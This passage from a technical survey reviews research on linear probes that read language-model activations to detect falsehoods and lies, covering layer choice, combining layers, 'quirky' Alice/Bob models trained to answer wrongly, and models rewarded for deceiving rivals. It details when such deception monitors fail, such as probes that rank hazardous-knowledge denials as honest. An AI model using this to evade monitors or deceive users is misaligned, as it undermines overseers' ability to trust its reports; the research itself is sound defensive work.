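It may also be better to count layers from the end than to use a percentage of depth. The three Qwen3 models have 28, 36 and 64 layers, and their median best layers were 7 to 11 layers from the end. Counting back ten layers gives layers 18, 26 and 54, all within three layers of the measured best. Using 69% depth gives layer 44 in the largest model, which is 9 to 13 layers too early. This may be because shallow and deep models use a similar number of final layers to prepare the next word.

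The best layer's position is steadier when counted from the end only across model sizes. Across datasets, it ranged from 3 to 15 layers before the end. Counting from the end also fails for the Llama and Mistral models that Lee and colleagues studied, where the best layer was 16 to 20 layers before the end.

Roy and colleagues report the widest spread in best depth, though much of it may be noise. The best depth was 9% for GPT-2 Small, 45% for Pythia-160M, 47% for Pythia-1.4B, 59% for GPT-2 XL, 25% for Pythia-6.9B and 85% for Qwen2.5-7B. With 500 questions, an AUROC near 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the ranking of layers can easily change by chance. In Pythia-160M, the AUROC before the answer was 0.48, which is no better than guessing, so its "best layer" means little. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probabilities the model assigned to its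 own words predicted errors better than the probe did.

For a seventh model, Pythia-410M, the best layer was the embedding layer, at 0% depth. Roy and colleagues warn that this result may come from an error in how they extracted the activations.

Gorbett and colleagues found little difference between the last layer and layers at 50% or 75% depth. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in only one of twelve comparisons. If depth had no effect, twelve independent comparisons would still produce at least one such result 46% of the time. But they tested nothing below 50% depth, so the study does not contradict the finding that early layers are worse.

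Their prompts may also have flattened the curve. Each one ended with a question about whether the claim was true and the answer "Yes" or "No", and the probe took its reading at that final word. Asking for a verdict may keep the truth signal readable up to the last layer, which would fit the earlier finding that an answer cue changes the truth direction. No one has tested this explanation directly.

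### Early and late layers for different lies

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes at 20% and 66% depth in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained probes on relatively simple honest and deceptive replies and tested them on four other kinds of lie. They also trained a separate probe on each of those four kinds and tested it on held-out examples of the same kind. The table gives AUROC for the logistic-regression probes.

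| Lie | Trained on other lies, 20% depth | Trained on other lies, 66% depth | Trained on this lie, 20% depth | Trained on this lie, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender, which it has to keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question about weapons or hacking when the context is harmful | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
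| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The deeper layer was better for the first two lies and worse for the third. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that, in harmful contexts, deeper layers may lose surface features that help the probe. Another explanation is that the direction learned from other lies stopped working at the deeper layer, even though that layer contained no less usable information. Results from probes trained on the same kind of lie support this, since their AUROC for the wrong answers about weapons or hacking rose from 0.75 to 0.82 with depth. The comparison is imperfect because these probes read a different token, at the end of a follow-up question about whether the reply had been deceptive.

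The transferred probe separated wrong answers from honest ones slightly better at 66% depth than at 20%, but in reverse. Its AUROC was 0.31 at 66% depth and 0.64 at 20%, and 0.31 is further from the chance level of 0.5. For denials of hazardous knowledge, the probe ranked lies below honest replies at both depths.

The results also depended on the kind of lie in the training data. Moustafa and colleagues trained separate probes on fabrications, exaggerations and omissions. On wrong answers about weapons or hacking, training on fabrications worked best at 20% depth, and training on omissions worked best at 66%. Averaged over the four tests, omissions worked best at 20% and exaggerations at 66%. Training on all three together was never best.

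These results come from two depths of one model, without significance tests. The reversal was much weaker in Gemma-2-27B at about 67% depth, where the AUROCs for the two harmful-context lies were 0.48 and 0.35. The study shows that the same depth can score well on one lie and badly on another, but it doesn't identify the best depth for each.

### Prompts matter more than the choice among middle layers

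In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes to find out which design choices matter. Each probe learned to distinguish whether the model had been told to be honest or deceptive, using the same factual statements after both instructions. The standard setup left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not just learn whether the statement was true. The researchers varied the instructions, statements, choice of tokens and layer, then tested the probes on replies the model had written itself.

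An analysis of variance divides the variation in AUROC among these choices:

| Source of variation | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Variance is measured in squared units, so the square root of the ratio of the variances gives a better sense of the typical effect. For Gemma, √(70.6/2.7) is 5.1, so changing the instructions typically moved AUROC about five times as much as changing the layer. For Llama, the ratio is 3.5.

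These shares depend on which options the experiment included. In Gemma, the researchers compared only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, or 48% to 74% depth, where other studies also find fairly small differences. Including a layer at 5% depth would probably have increased the share due to layer. The instructions varied far more, with 57 pairs that included seven controls about behaviour that is not deceptive. The result is good evidence that instructions matter more than the choice among middle layers, but not that any layer will work.

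Matching the instructions to the lie could improve detection a lot. The standard pair of instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets, and the best single replacement gave 0.721. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair for each dataset with hindsight, the average rose to 0.797. On one dataset, where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

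Mrykhin and Malykh also improved probes by inserting a few trained vectors among the prompt's embeddings, leaving the model unchanged. In Qwen3-8B, this raised AUROC on trivia from 0.762 to 0.856, even though the ordinary probe already used the layer that did best on a validation set.

### Ways to choose a layer

The simplest way to choose a layer is to use a fixed depth. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, the average AUROC was 0.910 at 25% depth, 0.941 at 50%, 0.934 at 75% and 0.918 at the last layer. Choosing a layer at random also gave 0.918. Choosing the best layer for each model and dataset gave 0.952, only 0.011 more than always using the layer at 50% depth.

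Another method, which Bürger and colleagues used, ranks layers by how far apart the two classes are relative to the spread within each class:

ratio = |μ₁ − μ₀|² / (variance within the classes).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for true and false statements. The ratio is quick to compute, but it treats all variation within a class as noise, even when a probe could cancel some of it.

The ratio of the squared distance between the class averages to the total variance within each class can be higher at a layer where a linear probe separates true from false statements less well. Suppose the label y is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and n and m are independent noise with a variance of 1. Layer A stores y + n in one coordinate and n in the other, so its ratio is 1/2 = 0.5. Layer B stores 2y + n in one coordinate and m in the other, so its ratio is 4/2 = 2. But a linear probe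 at layer A can subtract the second coordinate from the first and recover y exactly, giving an AUROC of 1. At layer B, the second coordinate can't be used to cancel the noise in the first, and if the noise is Gaussian, the best possible AUROC is 0.92.

Real activations show a similar gap. Lee and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.834 when they scored texts only along the line between the two class averages, compared with 0.952 for a full probe. A method that accounted for how the dimensions vary together reached 0.920. Combining the five layers with the greatest separation along the line between the averages gave an AUROC of 0.943, while combining the five best layers by cross-validation gave 0.954.

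Cross-validation measures how well a probe performs on examples it was not trained on. For each layer, the researcher divides the labelled data into, say, five parts, trains the probe on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test set. The researcher then chooses the layer with the highest average score. Lee and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to score all layers on 5,000 examples.

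When Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis with a stricter separation between the data for choosing layers and the data for the final test, the estimates changed by at most 0.010. Picking the best layer created little bias because they had many examples and accurate probes. The bias could be much larger in Roy and colleagues' results, because their probes are weak.

Patching, which copies vectors from one run of the model into another, can find layers where the model uses information that a linear probe may not be able to read there. In Prakash and colleagues' belief-tracking experiments, for example, patching worked at layers where the vector held only a pointer to the answer.

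The layer where knowledge is easiest to read may give little control over the answer. Roy and colleagues added the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers at the best probe layer in each of seven models, but no wrong answer became correct at any of the six strengths they tried. Lee and colleagues did get an effect at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, where moving activations along the difference between the class averages changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 5.8 percentage points. The logistic-regression direction classified texts more accurately but had a weaker and less regular effect.

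Mallen and colleagues choose the earliest layer that is informative on simple examples, not the layer with the highest score.

### The best layer on familiar data

All the methods that use labels find layers that work on the labeled data, but the feature that separates the two classes there may fail on other data. For example, cross-validation on plain city statements cannot distinguish the early-layer probes that rank negated statements backwards from the later-layer probes that rank them correctly.

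Probes are often accurate on data like their training data even when they transfer poorly to other data. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on each deception dataset and reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, while the standard probe, trained on simple facts, averaged 0.689. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two of the three question sets, and these scored between 0.51 and 0.57 on the third.

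Transfer can fail even when the questions stay the same. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.943 on prepared answers to TruthfulQA questions. When they applied the direction between the class averages to answers the model wrote itself, the AUROC was 0.477. The hallucination directions for the two sets of answers were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.095. A layer search on prepared answers would therefore give little indication of which layer to use for monitoring a model's own replies.

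A remedy is to leave out a whole dataset while training the probes and choose the layer that does best on that dataset. Gorbett and colleagues report that, with difference-in-means probes, the detector scored highest at 50% depth on familiar data (0.847) and at 75% on a dataset it had not seen (0.625). The differences between depths on unseen data were within the margin of error, so this result illustrates the problem but does not establish that 75% is better for transfer.

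Holding out one dataset to choose a layer helps only if that dataset resembles the eventual use. The layer Ying and colleagues chose transfers well among ordinary kinds of truth, but it may not be the best one for detecting sycophantic lies.

### Combining layers

Reading several layers avoids having to choose one. The simplest approach trains a separate probe at each of K layers and averages their predictions:

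p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K.

Concatenation joins the vectors from several layers into one long vector and trains a single probe on it. With five layers of 4,096 numbers each, that probe has 20,480 weights. Attention across layers uses a small network to set how much each layer counts for each input. It could rely on a middle layer for one kind of lie and a late layer for another, but it has more to learn from the same labels.

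| Study | Combination | Change in AUROC against a single layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Average of the five best layers | +0.002 |
| Lee and colleagues | Average of all layers | −0.008 |
| Lee and colleagues | Concatenation of layers at 25%, 50% and 75% depth | −0.082 |
| Lee and colleagues | Attention across layers | −0.024 |
| Roy and colleagues | Average | 1.2% to 2.1% lower |
| Roy and colleagues | Concatenation | 0.3% to 0.8% higher |
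| Roy and colleagues | Attention across layers | About the same |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Differences between four layers at 60% to 85% depth | +0.011 on TruthfulQA, +0.017 on HaluBench |

Averaging helps to the extent that the probes make different mistakes. If K equally good probes have errors with variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of the average is

σ²(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

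Averaging five probes with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth, which would raise an AUROC of 0.952 to almost 1 if the errors were Gaussian. With a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, the AUROC would rise only to 0.959. Lee and colleagues measured an increase to 0.954, which a correlation of about 0.97 would produce. Such a high correlation is plausible because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream.

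Averaging slightly beat the best single layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.0004 to 0.0086, and the difference was statistically significant in six. Lee and colleagues say the main benefit is not having to identify the best layer in advance. But their method already scores every layer by cross-validation, and using the top-scoring layer would do almost as well. Strengthening regularisation, the penalty on large weights, helped much more. On instruction-tuned models it raised the best single layer's score from 0.935 to 0.957, and averaging then added 0.003.

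The studies disagree about both averaging and concatenation. Lee and colleagues averaged only layers that did well, whereas Roy and colleagues do not specify which layers they averaged. For concatenation, Lee and colleagues used the full vectors from three fixed depths, while Roy and colleagues compressed their probes' activations to fewer than 200 dimensions. A concatenated probe could ignore the worse layers and match the best one, so the loss of 0.082 suggests it fitted noise in the training data. The attention result comes from a probe that other researchers designed for text the model generates itself, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

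The gains that Hussain and Kantarcioglu report shrink against a different single-layer baseline. Their four-layer probe beat single-layer probes that also averaged over the answer's tokens. But a single-layer probe that read only the last token scored 0.751 on TruthfulQA and 0.911 on HaluBench, against 0.729 and 0.915 for the four-layer probe. Choosing a better token therefore helped about as much as adding three layers.

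The FIBS probes for detecting lies, published in October 2026, cover a wider range, with six layers between 30% and 90% depth. Showing that combining layers makes such a probe more accurate requires comparing it with the same probe on its best single layer, using the same tokens and training data.

Combining layers should help most when they hold different information, as they did for one process in Shai and colleagues' belief-state experiments. The hallucination datasets show little sign of this. Combining layers might help more with detecting lies, since the best depth seems to vary with the kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues propose separate probes for different contexts and a mechanism to choose among them, but they did not build one.

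Averaging also discards the disagreement between layers. Probe scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as two scores of 0.5, which indicate uncertainty rather than disagreement. A linear probe trained on the two scores cannot detect the disagreement either, because "exactly one score is high" is an exclusive-or. A detector needs a nonlinear step or an explicit measure of the gap, such as |p₁ − p₂|.

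## Models trained to give two different answers

On most labelled data, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give, so comparing probes across layers can't show whether the best probe reads the model's knowledge or its upcoming output. Mallen and colleagues separated the two by training models to answer correctly on some prompts and incorrectly on others. Their study is the most direct test of whether a probe's layer determines which of the two it reads.

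### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on yes-or-no questions whose prompts contained either the name Alice or the name Bob. The training answers were correct when the name was Alice, but followed a rule that produced systematic errors when it was Bob. These "quirky" models are model organisms, meaning models trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test detectors against it.

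The 12 datasets cover capital cities, cities' hemispheres, city populations, authors, science questions, sentiment, natural language inference (whether one sentence follows from another), addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition and squaring. Mallen and colleagues trained eight base models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, separately on each dataset, which gave 96 quirky models.

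The main experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two much narrower matrices to a weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, the two narrow matrices contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the original's 16.8 million.

Suppose, for illustration, that Bob's rule for addition makes the first digit of every sum one too high:

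| Statement | Answer with "Alice" | Answer with "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| 37 + 15 = 52 | True | False |
| 37 + 15 = 62 | False | True |
| 37 + 15 = 50 | False | False |

The last statement is false and Bob also calls it false, so it can't show whether a probe tracks the truth or Bob's answers. The most informative score is therefore AUROC on the statements where the characters disagree. It is 1 if the probe ranks them as Alice would and 0 if it ranks them as Bob would.

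### Two labels that coincide

In Alice's contexts, a statement's truth and the model's answer give the same label, except when the model makes a mistake. A probe trained there may learn to predict either one, and held-out examples from Alice's contexts can't show which. Simple training cases can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator for the same reason.

Bob's contexts separate the labels. If a probe trained on Alice's contexts still gives the correct answer there, it generalises in a context-independent way. If it switches to Bob's answer along with the output, its generalisation is context-dependent. Mallen and colleagues tested several transfers:

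| Transfer | Training examples | Test examples | What the transfer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice to Bob | Alice's contexts | Bob's contexts | Whether the probe keeps to the truth when the output does not |
| Bob to Alice | Bob's contexts | Alice's contexts | Whether what a probe learns alongside wrong outputs carries over to right ones |
| Easy to hard | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whether the probe copes with greater difficulty |
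| Alice-easy to Bob-hard | Alice's easy questions | Bob's hard questions | Whether the probe copes with both changes at once |

Training a probe on Alice's easy questions and testing it on Bob's hard ones (Alice-easy to Bob-hard) is the closest to how someone would use such a probe in practice. People can label easy questions in settings where they trust the model, but they need the probe for hard questions in settings where they don't.

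The study compared seven linear probing methods, which Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, list in their replication. Logistic regression and difference-in-means each appear in two versions, one for single prompts and one for contrast pairs, which present the same question with each of its two possible answers. Linear discriminant analysis starts from the difference between the class averages and corrects it for the way activations vary within each class:

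w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. The other two methods find a direction without labels. One is contrast-consistent search. The other, contrastive representation clustering, takes the direction along which the differences between the two halves of each contrast pair vary most.

### Truth in the middle, sometimes output at the end

Middle-layer probes trained on Alice's contexts mostly still gave the correct answer in Bob's, but later-layer probes sometimes matched the model's wrong output. A middle-layer probe and a late-layer one can therefore disagree about a question from Bob even if both were almost perfect on Alice's questions.

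Mallen and colleagues summarise the transfer by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (P_B − M_B) / (M_A − M_B).

Here P_B is the probe's AUROC against the correct answers in Bob's contexts, while M_A and M_B are the AUROCs of the model's own output in Alice's and Bob's contexts. Suppose the output scores 0.90 in Alice's contexts and 0.20 in Bob's, a gap of 0.70. A probe that scores 0.823 in Bob's contexts recovers (0.823 − 0.20)/0.70, or 89%, of the gap. A probe that scores 0.725 recovers 75%.

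The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap from Alice to Bob, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions.

The late layers' errors could mean that the model discards the correct answer once it has settled on Bob's. To check, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the true labels in Bob's contexts. At the final layer these probes reached an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probes in Alice's contexts. So a linear probe could still read the correct answer at the final layer, even though the output had been pushed towards Bob's. The probes could not have reached that score just by reversing the output, because Bob's rule gives the right answer to some questions.

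A layer with two coordinates shows how a probe can switch from truth to output while the truth stays readable. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let o be 1 if the model will answer "True" and −1 if it will answer "False". Suppose the layer stores a·t in one coordinate and b·o in the other. In Alice's contexts o = t, so a difference-in-means probe has weights proportional to (a, b). On questions where Bob is wrong, o = −t, and the probe's score is

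a·(a·t) + b·(−b·t) = (a² − b²)·t.

A middle layer might have a = 3 and b = 1, which gives a score of 8t, so the probe's answer matches the truth. A later layer might have a = 3 and b = 5, which gives a score of −16t, so the probe's answer matches the output. The truth coordinate is the same in both layers, and both probes classify Alice's questions perfectly. A probe trained on examples from both contexts could put all its weight on the first coordinate and read the truth at either depth. The same formula explains why probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones, except that here the coming output replaces the polarity-dependent direction.

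The middle layers may also contain the answer the model is about to give. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) describes probes that predict whether a model will answer "True" or "False" under three instructions, including one to deceive. Their accuracy peaked around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (44% depth) and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (50%). This evidence is weaker if each instruction had its own probe, because a model that follows an instruction to deceive gives the opposite of the true answer, so a truth probe with its sign reversed would predict the output just as well.

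### The Earliest Informative Layer

If the output becomes more prominent with depth, it makes sense to read the model as soon as its knowledge is available. This is the idea behind the Earliest Informative Layer rule that Mallen and colleagues use. It selects the first layer where

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (highest AUROC − 0.5),

with AUROC measured on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. Subtracting 0.5 means that the rule compares how far each layer is above chance. In the following example, all the numbers are invented:

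| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC in Alice's contexts | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| AUROC in Bob's contexts | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The highest score in Alice's contexts is 0.96, so the threshold is 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.46 = 0.937. Layer 4 scores just below this, and the rule selects layer 5. Choosing the highest-scoring layer would have given layer 6, where the probe ranks most of Bob's questions backwards.

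The 95% figure is a convention. At 90%, the threshold in this example would be 0.914 and the rule would select layer 4. The rule uses no labels from Bob's contexts, which makes it practical for monitoring but means it works only if knowledge becomes readable before the coming output starts to dominate the probe.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group where several of these researchers worked, used the quirky models to test a more elaborate probing method. It combined labels with requirements such as giving paraphrases of a statement similar scores. At the Earliest Informative Layer, nearly all versions of the method did well if they favoured directions along which the activations varied strongly. Averaged over all layers, the added complexity helped very little. The best settings had an Alice-easy to Bob-hard AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for plain difference-in-means and 0.611 for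 contrastive representation clustering.

### Replication and what the average hides

Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on BTLM 3B, which is a transformer like the models discussed so far, and on Mamba 2.8B. Mamba is a recurrent neural network, which passes a compressed state from each token to the next instead of attending to all earlier positions. They used 11 of the datasets, leaving out city populations because every easy question there had the label "true". From Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, difference-in-means probes at the Earliest Informative Layer had an average AUROC of 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM. Logistic regression on contrast pairs, the best method in the original study, averaged 0.76 and 0.71. (The paper's summary gives 0.52 for BTLM, which does not match its scores for the individual datasets.)

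The results varied widely by task. The table applies the formula to Mamba's scores on hard questions, assuming they were all measured against the correct answers. The probe uses the difference-in-means method.

| Task | Output with "Alice" | Output with "Bob" | Probe with "Bob" | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 92% |
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 84% |
| Subtraction | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 67% |
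| Squaring | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.52 | −9% |
| Multiplication | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 271% |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | Undefined |

In squaring, the probe was close to chance, although the model's own output was fairly accurate with Alice. In multiplication, the probe did much better than the output even with Alice, and the small gap in the output's accuracy between the two names inflates the percentage. For capitals, the model was equally accurate with either name, so there was no gap to recover. Applying the formula to the average AUROCs over all 11 datasets gives 76% for Mamba and 70% for BTLM, close to the original 75%, but these averages include tasks where the transfer failed and tasks where the model had barely learned to give wrong answers.

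Stronger models can also fail to learn the errors. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the same tasks. Llama did not learn to behave differently for the two characters on science questions, hemispheres or authors, and Mistral did not learn to do so on modular addition or authors. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that Llama gave the true answers more weight in Bob's prompts than Mistral did. When the output is partly truthful, a probe that follows the output will also look partly truthful. A high score in Bob's contexts is therefore strong evidence of context-independent knowledge only where the output is reliably wrong.

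### How artificial the two characters are

Two names are also an unusually simple cue, because a detector could succeed just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore replaced them with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They used the new names to test anomaly detectors, which Mallen and colleagues had also tried, so it is still unclear whether the larger set of names changes how truth probes transfer at different depths.

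The order in which the models learn may help to preserve the correct answer inside them. Johnston and colleagues often saw models first learn to answer correctly and only then learn to treat Bob's questions differently. A faulty rule learned second could be a small addition to a computation that already produces the right answer, especially when LoRA changes the weights so little. Mallen and colleagues found weaker results when they trained all the weights. Varying the wording of the prompts also weakened the results, mostly for probes that learn without labels.

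Bob's errors also follow a fixed rule that researchers wrote, and the training doesn't reward the model for hiding what it knows. A model that learned to deceive people because it was rewarded for it could represent the truth differently. The experiment shows that a model can output a wrong answer while keeping a readable representation of the right one, but not how often this happens in models whose errors have other causes.

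There is some evidence from a larger model that the kind of training matters. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B to speak as historical figures, with 300 question–answer pairs for each. They read truth probes at layer 56 of 80 (70% depth), on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training raised the scores of false statements that the figure would have believed by only 0.05. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. In that case, the scores of false statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities rose by 0.28. Both results come from statements in the user's turn, so they show how the model represents a claim it reads, whereas the quirky-model probes concern an answer the model is about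 to give.

### Deception that pays

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied the same ambiguity in models that had learned to deceive for a reward. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. In the original scoring, the model earns 1 point for telling an ally the truth and loses 1 for lying. With a rival, it earns 1.5 points for lying and loses 2 for telling the truth. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two answers, so no letter always stands for the same bit.

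The prescribed answer is the true bit with allies and its opposite with rivals. On rivals, a probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is exactly one minus its AUROC for the true bit, because swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one. If a probe trained on allies has an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rivals, its AUROC for the prescribed answer there must be 0.994. A score near 0 for the true bit therefore can't establish that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

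The score of 0.006 is the average over three training runs of Gemma-2-9B in which the model lied to every rival. The probes read the final layer, at the position just before the answer. Probes trained on allies and rivals together, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. Their score had reached 1.000 by layer 4 of 42 (10% depth) and stayed there through every later layer. The probes trained only on allies also reached 1.000 at earlier layers, but their scores began to fall in the middle layers.

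A probe from an early layer and one from the final layer disagree about nearly every rival's question, although the true bit is equally readable at both depths. Mallen and colleagues saw a milder form of this pattern. The mixed probes can't be combining only the prescribed answer and the user's role, because the true bit is the exclusive-or of the two and a linear probe can't compute that. However, the mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers.

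Lying did not always reverse the late probes. One Llama-3.1-8B model and one Mistral-7B model learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, so about half of those answers were false. The final-layer probes trained on allies still scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. In those models, an early probe and a late one would mostly have agreed even when the model's answer was false.

Probes can also disagree when they read the same layer. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B a series of differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, without changing its weights. For one wording, a probe trained on that prompt's ally examples and a probe carried over from another prompt both classified allies perfectly, but on rivals their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986, respectively. Both probes read the final layer and differed only in the direction they had learned.

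The prompts in these experiments contain the true bit, so a probe that scores 1.000 may just be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu therefore also tested prompts that state two quantities and a rule for deriving the bit from them. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, mixed probes stayed at chance through layer 16 (38% depth) and reached 1.000 by layer 24 (57%). Probes trained only on allies never got far above chance on rivals, with AUROC between 0.374 and 0.551 across the layers tested.

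The Earliest Informative Layer rule would not have helped in that case, since none of the tested layers gave a usable probe. It would probably have worked when the prompt stated the bit, because probes on the early layers still ranked rivals' questions correctly. This may be because a stated bit is readable long before the model prepares its answer, while a derived bit becomes readable at about the same depth as the answer. This model was also a poor example of deliberate deception, because it told allies the truth only 73% of the time and lied to rivals only 55% of the time. Three attempts to teach the behaviour by reward failed.

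Training on both kinds of context also requires labelled examples of the model deceiving someone, and nobody has these for a model they have not yet caught deceiving anyone.

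## How later layers override an answer formed earlier

In the quirky models, researchers could still read the correct answer at the last layer while the output was wrong. Similarly, in models without such training, an intermediate layer can seem to favour the right answer even though the model gives a different one. This can happen when a prompt contains false examples, a document contradicts what the model has learned, or a user asks for a lie. Some experiments trace this to components that suppress the right answer. Others suggest that the answer was never lost, or that its early lead meant little.

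### False examples in the prompt

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) tested 11 models on 14 datasets, giving them up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new text to classify. The labels were either all correct or all consistently wrong, with every positive review labelled "Negative", for instance. GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, classified 65.5% of the new texts correctly after correctly labelled examples and 37.4% after incorrectly labelled ones.

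Halawi and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to compare accuracy after correct and false examples. In early layers, accuracy was about the same after both. It diverged at what they call the critical layer, after which it tended to keep rising with correct examples and fell with false ones. In GPT-J the split came between layers 13 and 14 (46% to 50% depth) on all but two datasets, and in Llama-2-7B between layers 13 and 17 (41% to 53%). They call it overthinking when an intermediate layer gives better answers than the last one. In Llama-2-7B, layer 19 did better than the full model on all 14 datasets after false examples.

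Halawi and colleagues suspected that attention heads were copying the false labels. To do this, a head has to find earlier texts of the same class as the new one and attend to their labels. In a toy task where every vegetable is labeled "sport" and the new text is "beet", such a head attends to the labels after "tomato" and "kale" and raises the score of "sport". To find these heads, they added up each head's attention to the labels of same-class examples, then subtracted its total attention to the other labels divided by the number of other classes. With three classes, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to same-class labels and 0.2 to the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. These scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

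Researchers tested the idea by removing parts of the late layers. The table gives percentage accuracy after false examples, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | Full model | Late attention removed | Late feed-forward blocks removed | Late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |

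In GPT-J, removing late attention closed 40% of the gap between correct and false examples, while removing late feed-forward blocks did almost nothing. Neither removal helped in GPT-NeoX. Removing only the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J reduced the gap by 38.9% on average, while removing five random heads had little effect. Halawi and colleagues had chosen these heads using only the toy task, so the heads' behaviour carried over to real datasets. More than half of the gap remained, and some of it may come from heads they did not find and some from damage caused by setting a head's output to zero.

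The model might have treated the false labels as a new code in which "Negative" means positive. This possibility was tested by replacing the two sentiment labels with "A" and "B". Intermediate layers had done better than chance with the real words, but did no better than chance with the letters. Their answers therefore depended on what the labels mean.

### Stopping before the last layer

If late layers copy errors from the context, a model could avoid them by answering from an earlier layer. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, found overthinking in newer models too, including Llama-3-8B, and built a safeguard based on this finding. Their system stops at the first layer where the model's confidence in its most probable answer exceeds a threshold. If no layer reaches the threshold, the system gives the answer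 the model would have given without the context.

The researchers set the threshold using labelled examples. For each one, they subtract the error without context from the error with context and early stopping. The result is 1 if the context turned a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 otherwise. They then choose a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the average below a set limit such as 0.05.

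Earlier methods replaced negative values with zero. Suppose context spoils 10% of answers, each counted as +1, and repairs 20%, each counted as −1. The true average is −0.10, but replacing the negative values with zero makes it +0.10, so the earlier methods would reject a threshold that helps overall. Wynn and colleagues keep the benefit in the calculation by rescaling the values from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. Across nine tasks, their system ran more than 50% faster than previous approaches with the same kind of guarantee.

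The guarantee covers the average over data like the calibration set, so in the example above it would hold even though context spoils one answer in ten. Also, early stopping helps only if the model becomes confident in a good answer before reaching the layers that copy the bad one.

### Retrieved documents against memory

Late layers can also replace an answer from the prompt with one from memory. *CoRect* (Ma, Zhang and Nie, 2026) studied questions paired with a document that contradicted what the model had learned. In one example, the document gives 1980 as the start of Britain's "right to buy" scheme, and the model answers 1979. The researchers used the logit lens to track the correct answer's rank through the layers for 500 such conflicts from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

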